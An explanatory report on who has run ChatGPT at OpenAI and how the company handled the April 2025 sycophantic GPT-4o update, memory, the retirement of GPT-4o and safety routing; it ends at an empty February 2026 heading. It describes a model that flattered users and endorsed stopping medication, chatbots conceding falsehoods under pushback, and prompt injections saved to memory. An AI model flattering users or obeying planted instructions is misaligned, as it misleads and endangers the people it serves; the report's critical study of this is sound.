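# Who has run ChatGPT at OpenAI, and how they handled updates, memory, model retirement and user safety

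## Who has run ChatGPT, and with what authority

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI is a San Francisco company that started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. A user types or speaks a request, and a large language model writes a reply. The model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use ChatGPT to draft letters, write software, look things up and get advice about their health, work and marriages. The basic version is free, and individuals and companies can pay for more.

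OpenAI publishes its own counts of ChatGPT's weekly active users, the people who use it at least once in a week. There were 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in early August, according to a post by Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *3 posts tagged “nick-turley”*. The figure reached 800 million that October and 900 million by March 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put "our collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion. That total may include people who use only OpenAI's other products, so the last increase may be a little smaller than it looks.

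Two groups at OpenAI shape what a user gets. Researchers make the models, first through long training on text and then through post-training, which shapes how a model behaves in conversation. Product staff run the service around the models. They design the screens and features, set prices, study how people use the product, and decide which users get which model. Neither Turley nor Fidji Simo, the executive who later oversaw the product, managed the researchers. When OpenAI (2025) announced Simo's appointment, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Research, Compute (the chips and data centres) and Safety Systems would continue to report directly to him.

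The two groups overlap a good deal in daily work. Turley sees the model as the product, so he thinks a company has to improve it as it would any product, by finding out what people are trying to do, seeing where the model fails them, and fixing that. He set this out at length on Lenny's Podcast, in an interview recorded the day before GPT-5 came out (Rachitsky (2025), *Nick Turley*). Early on, he had begun writing down, case by case, what an ideal answer would look like. A colleague then told him that researchers called this an "eval", and he came to see evals as the common language between product staff and the people who train models. Evals gave a product manager some influence over training without any power to order it. The two groups also had to negotiate over chips, which Turley called "zero sum" in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), since a chip that is serving current users cannot also help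 to develop a future model.

### Nick Turley

Turley studied philosophy and computer science at Brown University, then managed products at Dropbox and Instacart. He came to OpenAI in 2022 more or less by accident, after asking Joanne Jang, a former Dropbox colleague, to get him off the waiting list for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. She told him he would have to interview for a job first. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI’s Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, writes that he joined as head of ChatGPT, but Turley says that ChatGPT did not yet exist and that OpenAI did hardly any product work. His brief was to help "commercialize" the technology. One of his first tasks was to fix the window blinds. He then sent out confidentiality agreements, and when he asked what they were for, he learned that they let staff talk to users, which he recognised as work he knew how to do.

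Turley first worked on the service through which OpenAI already sold developers access to its models. OpenAI wanted to learn quickly, but the service made this harder because every change to a model broke the applications customers had built on it, and complaints from the public arrived through the developers. So a group of volunteers held a hackathon with GPT-4, which had finished training but was not yet public, to try out ideas for what they called a "super assistant". These included a bot that joined meetings and a tool that helped with coding. Whenever they tested one of these narrower tools, people wanted to use it for something else.

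After some months of this, Turley lost patience and told the team to release something open-ended in ten days, which it did. The team spent those ten days only on packaging the model. Researchers had spent far longer teaching models to follow instructions and then to hold a conversation, and GPT-3.5, the older model inside the first ChatGPT, had been on sale to developers for at least six months. The team had planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5" and changed the name the night before the release. The first version kept no history of past chats. OpenAI planned to learn what it could from the demo over the holidays and shut it down after about a month.

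Several lasting features of the business date from those weeks, and Turley readily says that little planning went into them. OpenAI introduced subscriptions because the servers kept failing and it needed a way to turn away less serious users. The price of $20 a month came from a four-question survey that Turley posted to users on Discord, using the first method he found on Google. The next morning he read an article praising the questions as genius. OpenAI then made a version for companies because employers had begun to ban ChatGPT over privacy. Turley concludes that outsiders read more intention into such choices than there was.

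Turley then led ChatGPT for three and a half years. His authority was limited even within the product side of OpenAI. By August 2025, someone else ran the developer platform, Kevin Weil was chief product officer, and Turley described his own area as the various forms of chat.

Colleagues associated him with speed. In the early days he held a daily meeting with everyone who had to agree to a release. He used to ask whether a piece of work was "maximally accelerated", and staff eventually made the question into a pink emoji. He meant it partly as a thought exercise to find out which steps had to come first. He reasoned that the makers of ordinary software know what it can do and are unsure only whether people will like it, while many of a language model's abilities and failings show up only in use. A team that polishes a model before release will therefore probably polish the wrong things.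 He used this reasoning to defend even the menu of confusingly named models that ChatGPT long carried, which he admitted was an embarrassment.

He made an exception for safety. He told Rachitsky that new frontier models should go through a slow, fixed procedure, with outside testers trying to make the model misbehave and a published report on its risks. Product work around the models should move fast. The two are hard to separate if the model is the product. A small change to a model's manner counts as product work under this division but can still do harm, as the sycophantic update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 showed. Learning from a release also means letting users encounter its failures first.

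Turley's chief measure of success was retention, the share of users who still come back months later. When asked on BG2Pod to divide a hundred points among the numbers on his dashboard, he gave them all to retention, with three months as the test of lasting value. In most products, each group of new users shrinks steadily, but some people who leave ChatGPT return later. Turley attributes this to the time people need to discover what they can delegate to a machine. Rachitsky cited retention of about 90 per cent after one month and 80 per cent after six. Turley would not confirm those figures, but he called the company's numbers exciting.

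He credits a third of the improvement each to better models, features that researchers and product staff built together (search, memory), and the removal of obstacles, above all the requirement to log in. He gave the same split on Lenny's Podcast to explain retention and elsewhere to explain growth, so it is best taken as a rule of thumb.

Turley also insisted that OpenAI had no reason to keep people in the product for long. In Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an August 2025 episode of the Decoder podcast, he described the business model as simple: the product is free, and people who like it subscribe. ChatGPT then had about 20 million subscribers and 5 million business users, while the vast majority of users paid nothing. His argument has some force, since a subscriber who gets an answer in two minutes is worth as much as one who stays for an hour, and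 costs less to serve. But it depended on ChatGPT having no advertising, which Turley declined to rule out in the same conversation. Retention is also a poor guide to why people return, because the figures look the same whether someone finds the chatbot useful or cannot do without it. His October 2025 memo on daily use, discussed later under user safety, also fits uneasily with his claim.

He was unenthusiastic about chatbots, though he ran the best-known one. He said chat was simply the quickest thing to ship, and he was baffled that so many companies had copied it. He expected people to keep talking to computers in ordinary language, but did not see why the answer should always be a chat message when a model could make a spreadsheet or a small trip-planning application. In a strategy paper that surfaced in the Google antitrust case, he had written of making ChatGPT an interface to the internet.

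By October 2025 Turley preferred to compare ChatGPT to an operating system, the software on which other programs run. He told Axios, in *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025), that users might come to see it that way, though he granted that it was not literally one. In practice this meant letting outside companies such as Expedia and Uber put their applications inside ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried twice in 2023, with plugins and with a store for customised chatbots, and neither caught on. The new attempt raised questions about who sees a user's data and whether a company could pay for a better position. Turley told Zeff that OpenAI had not decided whether to allow paid placement.

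The goal remained the "super assistant" of 2022, though he had doubts about the phrase because most people have never had an assistant. He wanted a system that knows a user's aims without a long briefing, can do what a capable person with a computer could do, and builds up a relationship over time. In March 2026 he conceded that ChatGPT agent, an early version that could carry out tasks on a computer, had come slightly too soon because the models were not reliable enough for people to trust them with anything important. He had likened ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-only system that came before Windows, in August 2025, and he was still comparing it to a computer terminal in March 2026, when it had 200 million more users.

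He told Zeff that when he arrived at OpenAI, products existed to show off the research, and that people later spoke of them as the way to pay for it. He had come to see ChatGPT as the "delivery vehicle" of the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most human work, benefits everybody. Zeff noted that some OpenAI researchers feared the consumer business would overpower that mission.

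### Peter Deng

Peter Deng held the more senior title of vice president of consumer product from about 2023 to 2024. He had previously held product jobs at Facebook, Instagram, Uber and the software company Airtable, and he later became an investor at the venture firm Felicis. He left OpenAI before most of the events described below.

### Fidji Simo

Simo spent a decade at Meta, where she pushed the company towards video and ran the Facebook app. She became chief executive of Instacart in 2021 and took it public in 2023. She joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. On 7 May 2025 Altman announced that she would become CEO of Applications, a new post under him, and she started in August. OpenAI later changed the title to CEO of AGI Deployment.

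Simo's job was much broader than Turley's. In a WIRED interview, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*, Schiffer (2025) summed up the division as Altman running research and compute and Simo running everything else. The chief operating officer, the finance chief and Weil all reported to her, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026). But Altman had said he would stay close to key decisions, so a choice about ChatGPT after August 2025 might have been Turley's, Simo's or Altman's, and their job titles alone are not enough to tell which.

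Simo told Schiffer that the gap between what the models could do and how much people used them kept her awake. She also saw closing it as the answer to OpenAI's losses of billions of dollars a year. She reasoned that if ChatGPT could give everyone the shoppers, travel agents, financial advisers and health coaches that rich people have always had, many would pay well for it. She thought OpenAI had so far built only a small part of what it could sell to companies. She saw computing power as the limit. Pulse, a feature that prepares a personal briefing each morning, went only to subscribers on the most expensive plan because OpenAI lacked the chips to offer it more widely. Her argument is that the markets are large, but it leaves open whether revenue from them would exceed the cost of the computing.

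Advertising was a delicate subject for Simo because she had helped to build Facebook's advertising business. In late 2025 she said that ChatGPT did not recommend products for payment and that OpenAI had nothing to announce. In her experience, people dislike the use of personal data behind advertisements more than the advertisements themselves. By February 2026 she was explaining how advertisements in ChatGPT would work. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026) reports her saying that the model would resemble Google's, which responds to what a person is looking for, more than Facebook's, and that advertising would remain a minority of revenue "probably forever". Turley had described OpenAI as having nothing to gain from its users' time. The simplest support for that account was the lack of advertising, and that support was gone within six months, even if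 Simo is right about advertising's share of revenue.

She drew a lesson from Meta, which she thought had failed to anticipate the risks its products would create in society. She made mental health and jobs her first two initiatives at OpenAI. The jobs initiative consisted of a plan to certify 10 million workers in the use of AI and a marketplace to match them with employers.

Turley held that nobody can know what such a product does until people have it, whereas Simo's lesson was that a company has to think about the damage beforehand. A company can try to do both, but the two views lead to different decisions just before a release. When Schiffer suggested to Simo that Sora, OpenAI's video app, had launched with minimal safeguards, she defended its controls for parents and for people's likenesses. She then added, much as Turley would have, that the company was learning and refining from feedback.

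### The handover of 2026

This arrangement ended over three months. Simo went on leave in April 2026, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over product, at first as a stand-in. He now oversaw both ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*). OMR's speaker page, *Nick Turley*, listed Turley as Head of ChatGPT for an appearance at a Hamburg conference on 6 May. On 15 May, OpenAI moved him to enterprise products. Ashley Alexander took over consumer product, and Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex, took over core product and platform.

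Сизов reports that ChatGPT's growth had slowed late in 2025, that it had missed internal revenue targets, and that OpenAI turned towards coding tools, where it trailed its rival Anthropic. This commercial pressure would explain why the company wanted ChatGPT and Codex under one person, but not why Turley in particular moved.

On 9 July Simo left her full-time post for health reasons and became a part-time adviser (eNCA, *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health*, 2026). OpenAI split her duties three ways, and Brockman kept product strategy. He was still president in September, when Thompson interviewed him (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, 2026). That month OpenAI also set out to make ChatGPT an app store for AI (CNA, *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI*, 2026). This continued Turley's idea of ChatGPT as an operating system,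 though he no longer ran the product.

These dates matter for assigning responsibility. Turley headed ChatGPT during both the memory launch and the sycophancy rollback of April 2025, when Simo was a board member with no executive role. Simo became CEO of Applications shortly after users revolted over the loss of GPT-4o in early August 2025.

| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI, with research, compute and safety systems reporting to him | Throughout the events described here |
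| Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT | From the launch in November 2022 to 15 May 2026 |
| Nick Turley | Enterprise products | From 15 May 2026 |
| Peter Deng | Vice president of consumer product | About 2023 to 2024 |
| Fidji Simo | CEO of Applications, later CEO of AGI Deployment | August 2025 to July 2026 (on leave from April 2026) |
| Fidji Simo | Part-time adviser | From July 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | President, in charge of product | Product from April 2026, at first as a stand-in |
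| Ashley Alexander | Consumer product | From 15 May 2026 |
| Thibault Sottiaux | Core product and platform | From 15 May 2026 |

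## Releasing model updates and adding memory

OpenAI changes the models inside ChatGPT far more often than it renames them. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, the company released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. An update that reached everyone on 25 April 2025, while Turley was running ChatGPT, made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company then published two postmortems. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed and describes how OpenAI makes an update and decides whether to release it.

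### How the April 2025 update passed its checks

OpenAI starts work on an update with a base model, which has not yet been through post-training. It first trains the model to imitate ideal answers that people or existing models wrote. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and how well it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model.

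Staff test many small changes to this process separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse.

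A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal carries a tenth of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.54. If it carries half, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.65. The order flips at about 43 per cent, so three changes that each moved 15 per cent of the weight from the primary signal to users' approval would each leave the honest answer ahead on their own, but together would put the flattering one ahead. The postmortem doesn't give the real weights, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

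The new model then went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Hands-on "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its manner | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
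| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough for the model to go on to a trial with users |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked the new version |

The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. Both relied on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on the test whether or not its advice was good.

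OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to release the update when its numbers were good but some testers were uneasy. It went ahead because the users who tried the update had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The testers' objection was easy to discount because it was partly about tone and had no score attached. According to the postmortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

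The New York Times gave a somewhat different account that November, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too quick to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, some staff had identified the problem, even if it never appeared in the formal test results.

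The article names Turley as the person overseeing the update and quotes Altman announcing it on X, but it does not say who made the final decision. It reports that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too. Turley has argued that many of a model's failings show up only in use, but that is a weak defence here because people inside the company had noticed this failing before the release.

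### Rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Other answers were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI wrote that the model had fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

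Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second postmortem and compared it to the reports that engineers write after a service fails.

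The rollback solved less than either postmortem implied. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March version called GG, and Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Since March, Altman and other leaders had also been receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So the April update made an existing problem obvious, and after the rollback hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that was still sycophantic, though less so.

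### What OpenAI promised, and what came of it

In the first postmortem, OpenAI promised to train the model away from flattery, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let people choose among several personalities. In the second, it said it would treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more influence, and sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers. OpenAI had said little about the April update because it expected few people to notice, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

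Sycophancy fell by OpenAI's own measure. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, explains that these are rates on targeted tests, and adds that in early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. The improvement is large, and it is more convincing because it also appeared in ordinary use. But OpenAI chose the tests and the definition of sycophancy, and its recent embarrassment over the fault gave it a strong incentive to train against its own measure.

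Evidence from outside OpenAI is patchier. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found GPT-5 better than its predecessor in conversations about mental health, though their tests covered much more than flattery. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes work by researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M, which Cincinnati publicised in November 2026. The researchers could get chatbots to accept an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, by pushing back repeatedly. The chatbots refused at first but gave way after a few turns, so a test of first replies alone would miss the problem. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter ran five informal tests after users complained that the flattery was as bad as ever, and came away with a better impression than those users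 had.

An average can also hide higher rates of sycophancy on particular topics. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 for its chatbot Claude, covering conversations where people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position and kept praise in proportion. It labelled 9 per cent of the conversations sycophantic overall, but 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. The figures are not comparable with OpenAI's because the method was different. They suggest that flattery is hardest to remove where there is no agreed right answer, and ChatGPT could show the same pattern even with a low overall score.

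OpenAI kept some of its other promises fairly visibly. By the end of November 2025, users could choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality. When the company changed ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, it published a launch post and a separate safety report, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The report's safety section has no sycophancy score, but it covers emotional reliance, which no release test covered a year earlier. In the test, simulated users try to draw the model into bad behaviour over long conversations, and OpenAI measures the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy.

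It is harder to tell whether OpenAI will block a launch over a model's personality, since the public rarely hears about blocked launches. The release of GPT-5.5 Instant is limited evidence. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant, and a trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released it and said it would investigate why the two results differed. The decision was defensible, and it was better informed than the one in April 2025 because this time OpenAI had checked the trial for harmful replies as well as for signs that users were pleased.

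### How memory works

On 10 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past conversations. A memory feature changes the information the model has about the user when it answers, but not the underlying model. It can therefore change ChatGPT's behaviour for one person but not another, which makes it harder to test than a new model.

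OpenAI released the first version of memory, called saved memories, to a small group of users on 13 February 2024 and had extended it to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users by that September. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes it as a list of facts. Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT can save a detail without being asked, such as a toddler's love of jellyfish, and use it later when suggesting a birthday card. Users can read the list, delete single items or clear it. OpenAI stores the list separately from conversations, so deleting a chat does not delete what ChatGPT saved from it. After the trial, OpenAI began notifying users whenever the list changes.

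ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, and the entries went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. To address these problems, OpenAI let ChatGPT reference chat history in April 2025. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, goes through past conversations and works out what may be useful later. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that covered recent conversations. Because the process does not keep every detail, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to know.

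Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that OpenAI began releasing a new memory system in early June 2026 that relies mainly on dreaming. The system updates its stored memories, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. Paying users in the United States got it first. OpenAI could afford to offer it to free users too because it had cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of its previous level.

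The new system replaces the list with a written summary, which the user can correct. The summary leaves some things out, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. Below an answer, ChatGPT may also show sources that helped to personalise it, such as an old chat or an email, though these may be incomplete too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* dates the display of sources to the model change of May 2026.

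Deleting information from ChatGPT's memory has become more work as memory has come to draw on more sources. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget about their divorce must remove it from the memory summary and any saved memories, delete the chats and files that mention it, and disconnect any email account that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to raise the subject but doesn't delete the information from any of these sources. A simpler option is to stop ChatGPT from referencing chat history. OpenAI then schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, though the chats themselves remain. A user can also open a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized", which neither uses existing memories nor creates new ones.

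### Arguments over memory

OpenAI's case for memory is that people should not have to introduce themselves every time. In one example, a diver asks what to buy for an underwater camera flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general guide and leaves the diver to check which parts fit together. With memory, it uses stored details of the diver's camera, housing and flashes to recommend a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single product will work fully with both kinds of flash. The second answer is more useful, and it is close to what Turley meant by an assistant that needs no long briefing.

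Turley counted memory among the features that had improved retention. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more they use it. That also means long-standing users give up more by moving to a competitor. The company has kept extending the feature. In May 2026 it gave the new default model stronger personalisation, at first for paying users on the web, although Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that small changes to a chatbot's tone or memory can provoke a backlash. On 9 June, free users began to get a version that draws on fewer past chats, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

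Critics object first to profiles that users did not write and cannot fully see. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, complained about ChatGPT's use of past chats six weeks after the feature appeared, and wrote that the nearest thing to an official announcement he could find was a tweet. The older list of stored memories, which users can read, raises a similar worry. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 stored memories, which found that ChatGPT had initiated most of them and that they often contained psychological or personal information.

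OpenAI usually replies that the user is in control. The controls are real, and the 2026 summary and sources partly address Willison's complaint. But these tools work only for people who know that the profile exists and check it, and even those people see only part of it.

OpenAI has also loosened its position on sensitive facts. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless a user asked. On its current help page, it warns that memory can include sensitive information that a user shares, and recommends a temporary chat to anyone who wants to avoid this. In its product for healthcare organisations, OpenAI leaves the improved memory off by default and tells customers not to enter protected health information while using it.

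OpenAI may use the chats and memories of personal accounts to train its models unless the user turns that setting off. Turning memory off also does less than many users would assume, because OpenAI reserves the right to use past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. There is a good reason for this exception, since signs that someone is in danger may be spread over several conversations.

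Memory also creates a security risk. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will obey it. The harm normally ends with the conversation, but an instruction saved to memory could influence later conversations that don't involve the original page or email. The risk grows as memory draws on more sources, which now include connected apps such as Gmail.

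OpenAI's main defence is to train models to ignore such instructions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to hidden instructions in outside material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent in the company's own tests. In a harder set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, covering coding, tools and computer use, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27 per cent for the previous model to 8.5 per cent. These results are encouraging for memory too, but a planted memory can take effect in many conversations, so even a low success rate matters more there.

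Finally, memory may make flattery worse. A chatbot that knows a user's opinions, ambitions and grievances has more to agree with, and can make its agreement sound more personal. In its second postmortem, OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. When TWiT's presenter, Mikah Sargent, tested GPT-6 for sycophancy in November 2026, he used unpersonalised chats to keep his own memories out of the results. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it cannot show how memory affects sycophancy, and most regular users have memories switched on. Measuring that effect would require putting the same questions to the same model with and without a user's history. OpenAI judged its 2026 memory system on whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, criteria that do not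 cover whether it also becomes more agreeable.

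## Retiring a model that users are attached to

When OpenAI releases a new model, it has to decide whether to keep the old one. Keeping it ties up chips, lengthens the menu users choose from, and leaves people exposed to its known faults. Withdrawing it disrupts routines people have built around how it writes, and some users feel they have lost a friend. How much notice users get also matters. By August 2025, OpenAI was telling developers and large companies in advance when models would be retired, but not individual subscribers.

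GPT-4o was especially hard to remove because users had so long to get used to it. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI had also tried to roll back the model's flattery that April.

### The first attempt, August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. In ChatGPT, it combined a fast model, a slower one that reasons before it answers, and a router that analyses each query and sends it to one of the two (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI wanted the router to replace the confusing menu of models. Many users had never used that menu, so they had stayed on GPT-4o and missed a year of improvements.

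OpenAI withdrew eight older models as each account received GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) points out that there was no transition period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. *OpenAI Releases GPT-5, Says It’s Shutting Down All Previous Models* (Tangermann) quotes the company as announcing, "We're deprecating all of our old models." Turley later said that subscribers to the $200 Pro plan had kept the older models.

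The router then broke for much of the first day. Altman posted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many people therefore first compared GPT-4o with a malfunctioning GPT-5, and the fault probably caused some of the early complaints about quality.

On Friday, OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit, where users complained most about losing GPT-4o. One user relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and did not need a better coding model. Around midday in California, Altman replied that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. He also promised to double their GPT-5 limits, make it clearer which model was answering, and make the reasoning mode easier to select manually.

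GPT-4o returned over the weekend, at first behind a "show legacy models" setting, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On Sunday, Altman told paying users to expect 3,000 reasoning messages a week, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In an 11 August post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, he wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on "was a mistake".

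On Tuesday 12 August OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the main menu for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. A new setting restored several other old models, and GPT-5 gained "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" options. Within five days, OpenAI had brought back the menu it had hoped to abolish. GPT-4.5 stayed limited to the Pro plan because, Altman said, it "costs a lot of GPUs".

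Altman also wanted GPT-5 to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports. OpenAI soon made the change and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, according to Geekflare's *7 New ChatGPT Updates Rolled Out in the Past Week*. Free users did not get GPT-4o back, so anyone who missed it as a companion had to pay for it. By 18 August Altman had admitted that OpenAI "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

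Four days after the launch, Turley told Heath that failing to keep GPT-4o available, at least for a while, "was a miss". He said OpenAI had wanted to make ChatGPT simpler, because most people find choosing a model overwhelming, and that cost was "definitely" not the motive. OpenAI had kept the old models for Pro subscribers because it assumed power users would be on that plan, and had not realised how many were on cheaper ones. He had also expected people to be more attached to ChatGPT as a whole than to one model. He thought GPT-5 had already dealt with much of the criticism of GPT-4o, including criticism of its manner.

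The protest had not shown up in OpenAI's figures, and Turley said usage was growing well. He said OpenAI restored the model anyway because a product should serve both the average user and the most demanding ones. He warned that data can miss what power users feel, so a team also has to spend time where those users talk. This sensibly qualifies his usual reliance on retention, which could not have guided a decision made in a day.

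### Safety routing

Restoring GPT-4o put OpenAI in an awkward position. Shortly before the launch, the company had written that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and it was now selling access to the people who had missed the model most. Safety routing offered a compromise by letting users keep GPT-4o while another model answered some of their messages.

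OpenAI announced the plan on 2 September, saying it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whichever model the user had chosen. Users of GPT-4o noticed the switching later that month and objected. Turley replied that OpenAI had begun testing the system, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). When a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It decides this for each message.

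If someone discussing a recipe with GPT-4o mentions feeling hopeless since a divorce, GPT-5 may answer that message, and GPT-4o may answer the next one about the recipe. The voice then changes at the most personal point in the conversation. The system therefore replaced GPT-4o when users confided in it, which was why some of them had kept using it.

They also objected that they were paying to choose a model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to model releases, paraphrases a later complaint, about GPT-5.1, as "I pick the model I want and it ignores me". Altman had promised in August to be more open about which model was answering. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This is less open than labelling each answer, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking.

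Turley compared the system to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models. The mechanism is similar, but users who selected GPT-4o, unlike those who left the choice to the router, had not agreed to be switched. The better argument for overriding their choice is that a person in crisis may struggle to judge which model to talk to. But "sensitive and emotional topics" also include much ordinary sadness, and Turley's statement gave no figures for how often the system switched models or did so unnecessarily.

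### The second attempt, February 2026

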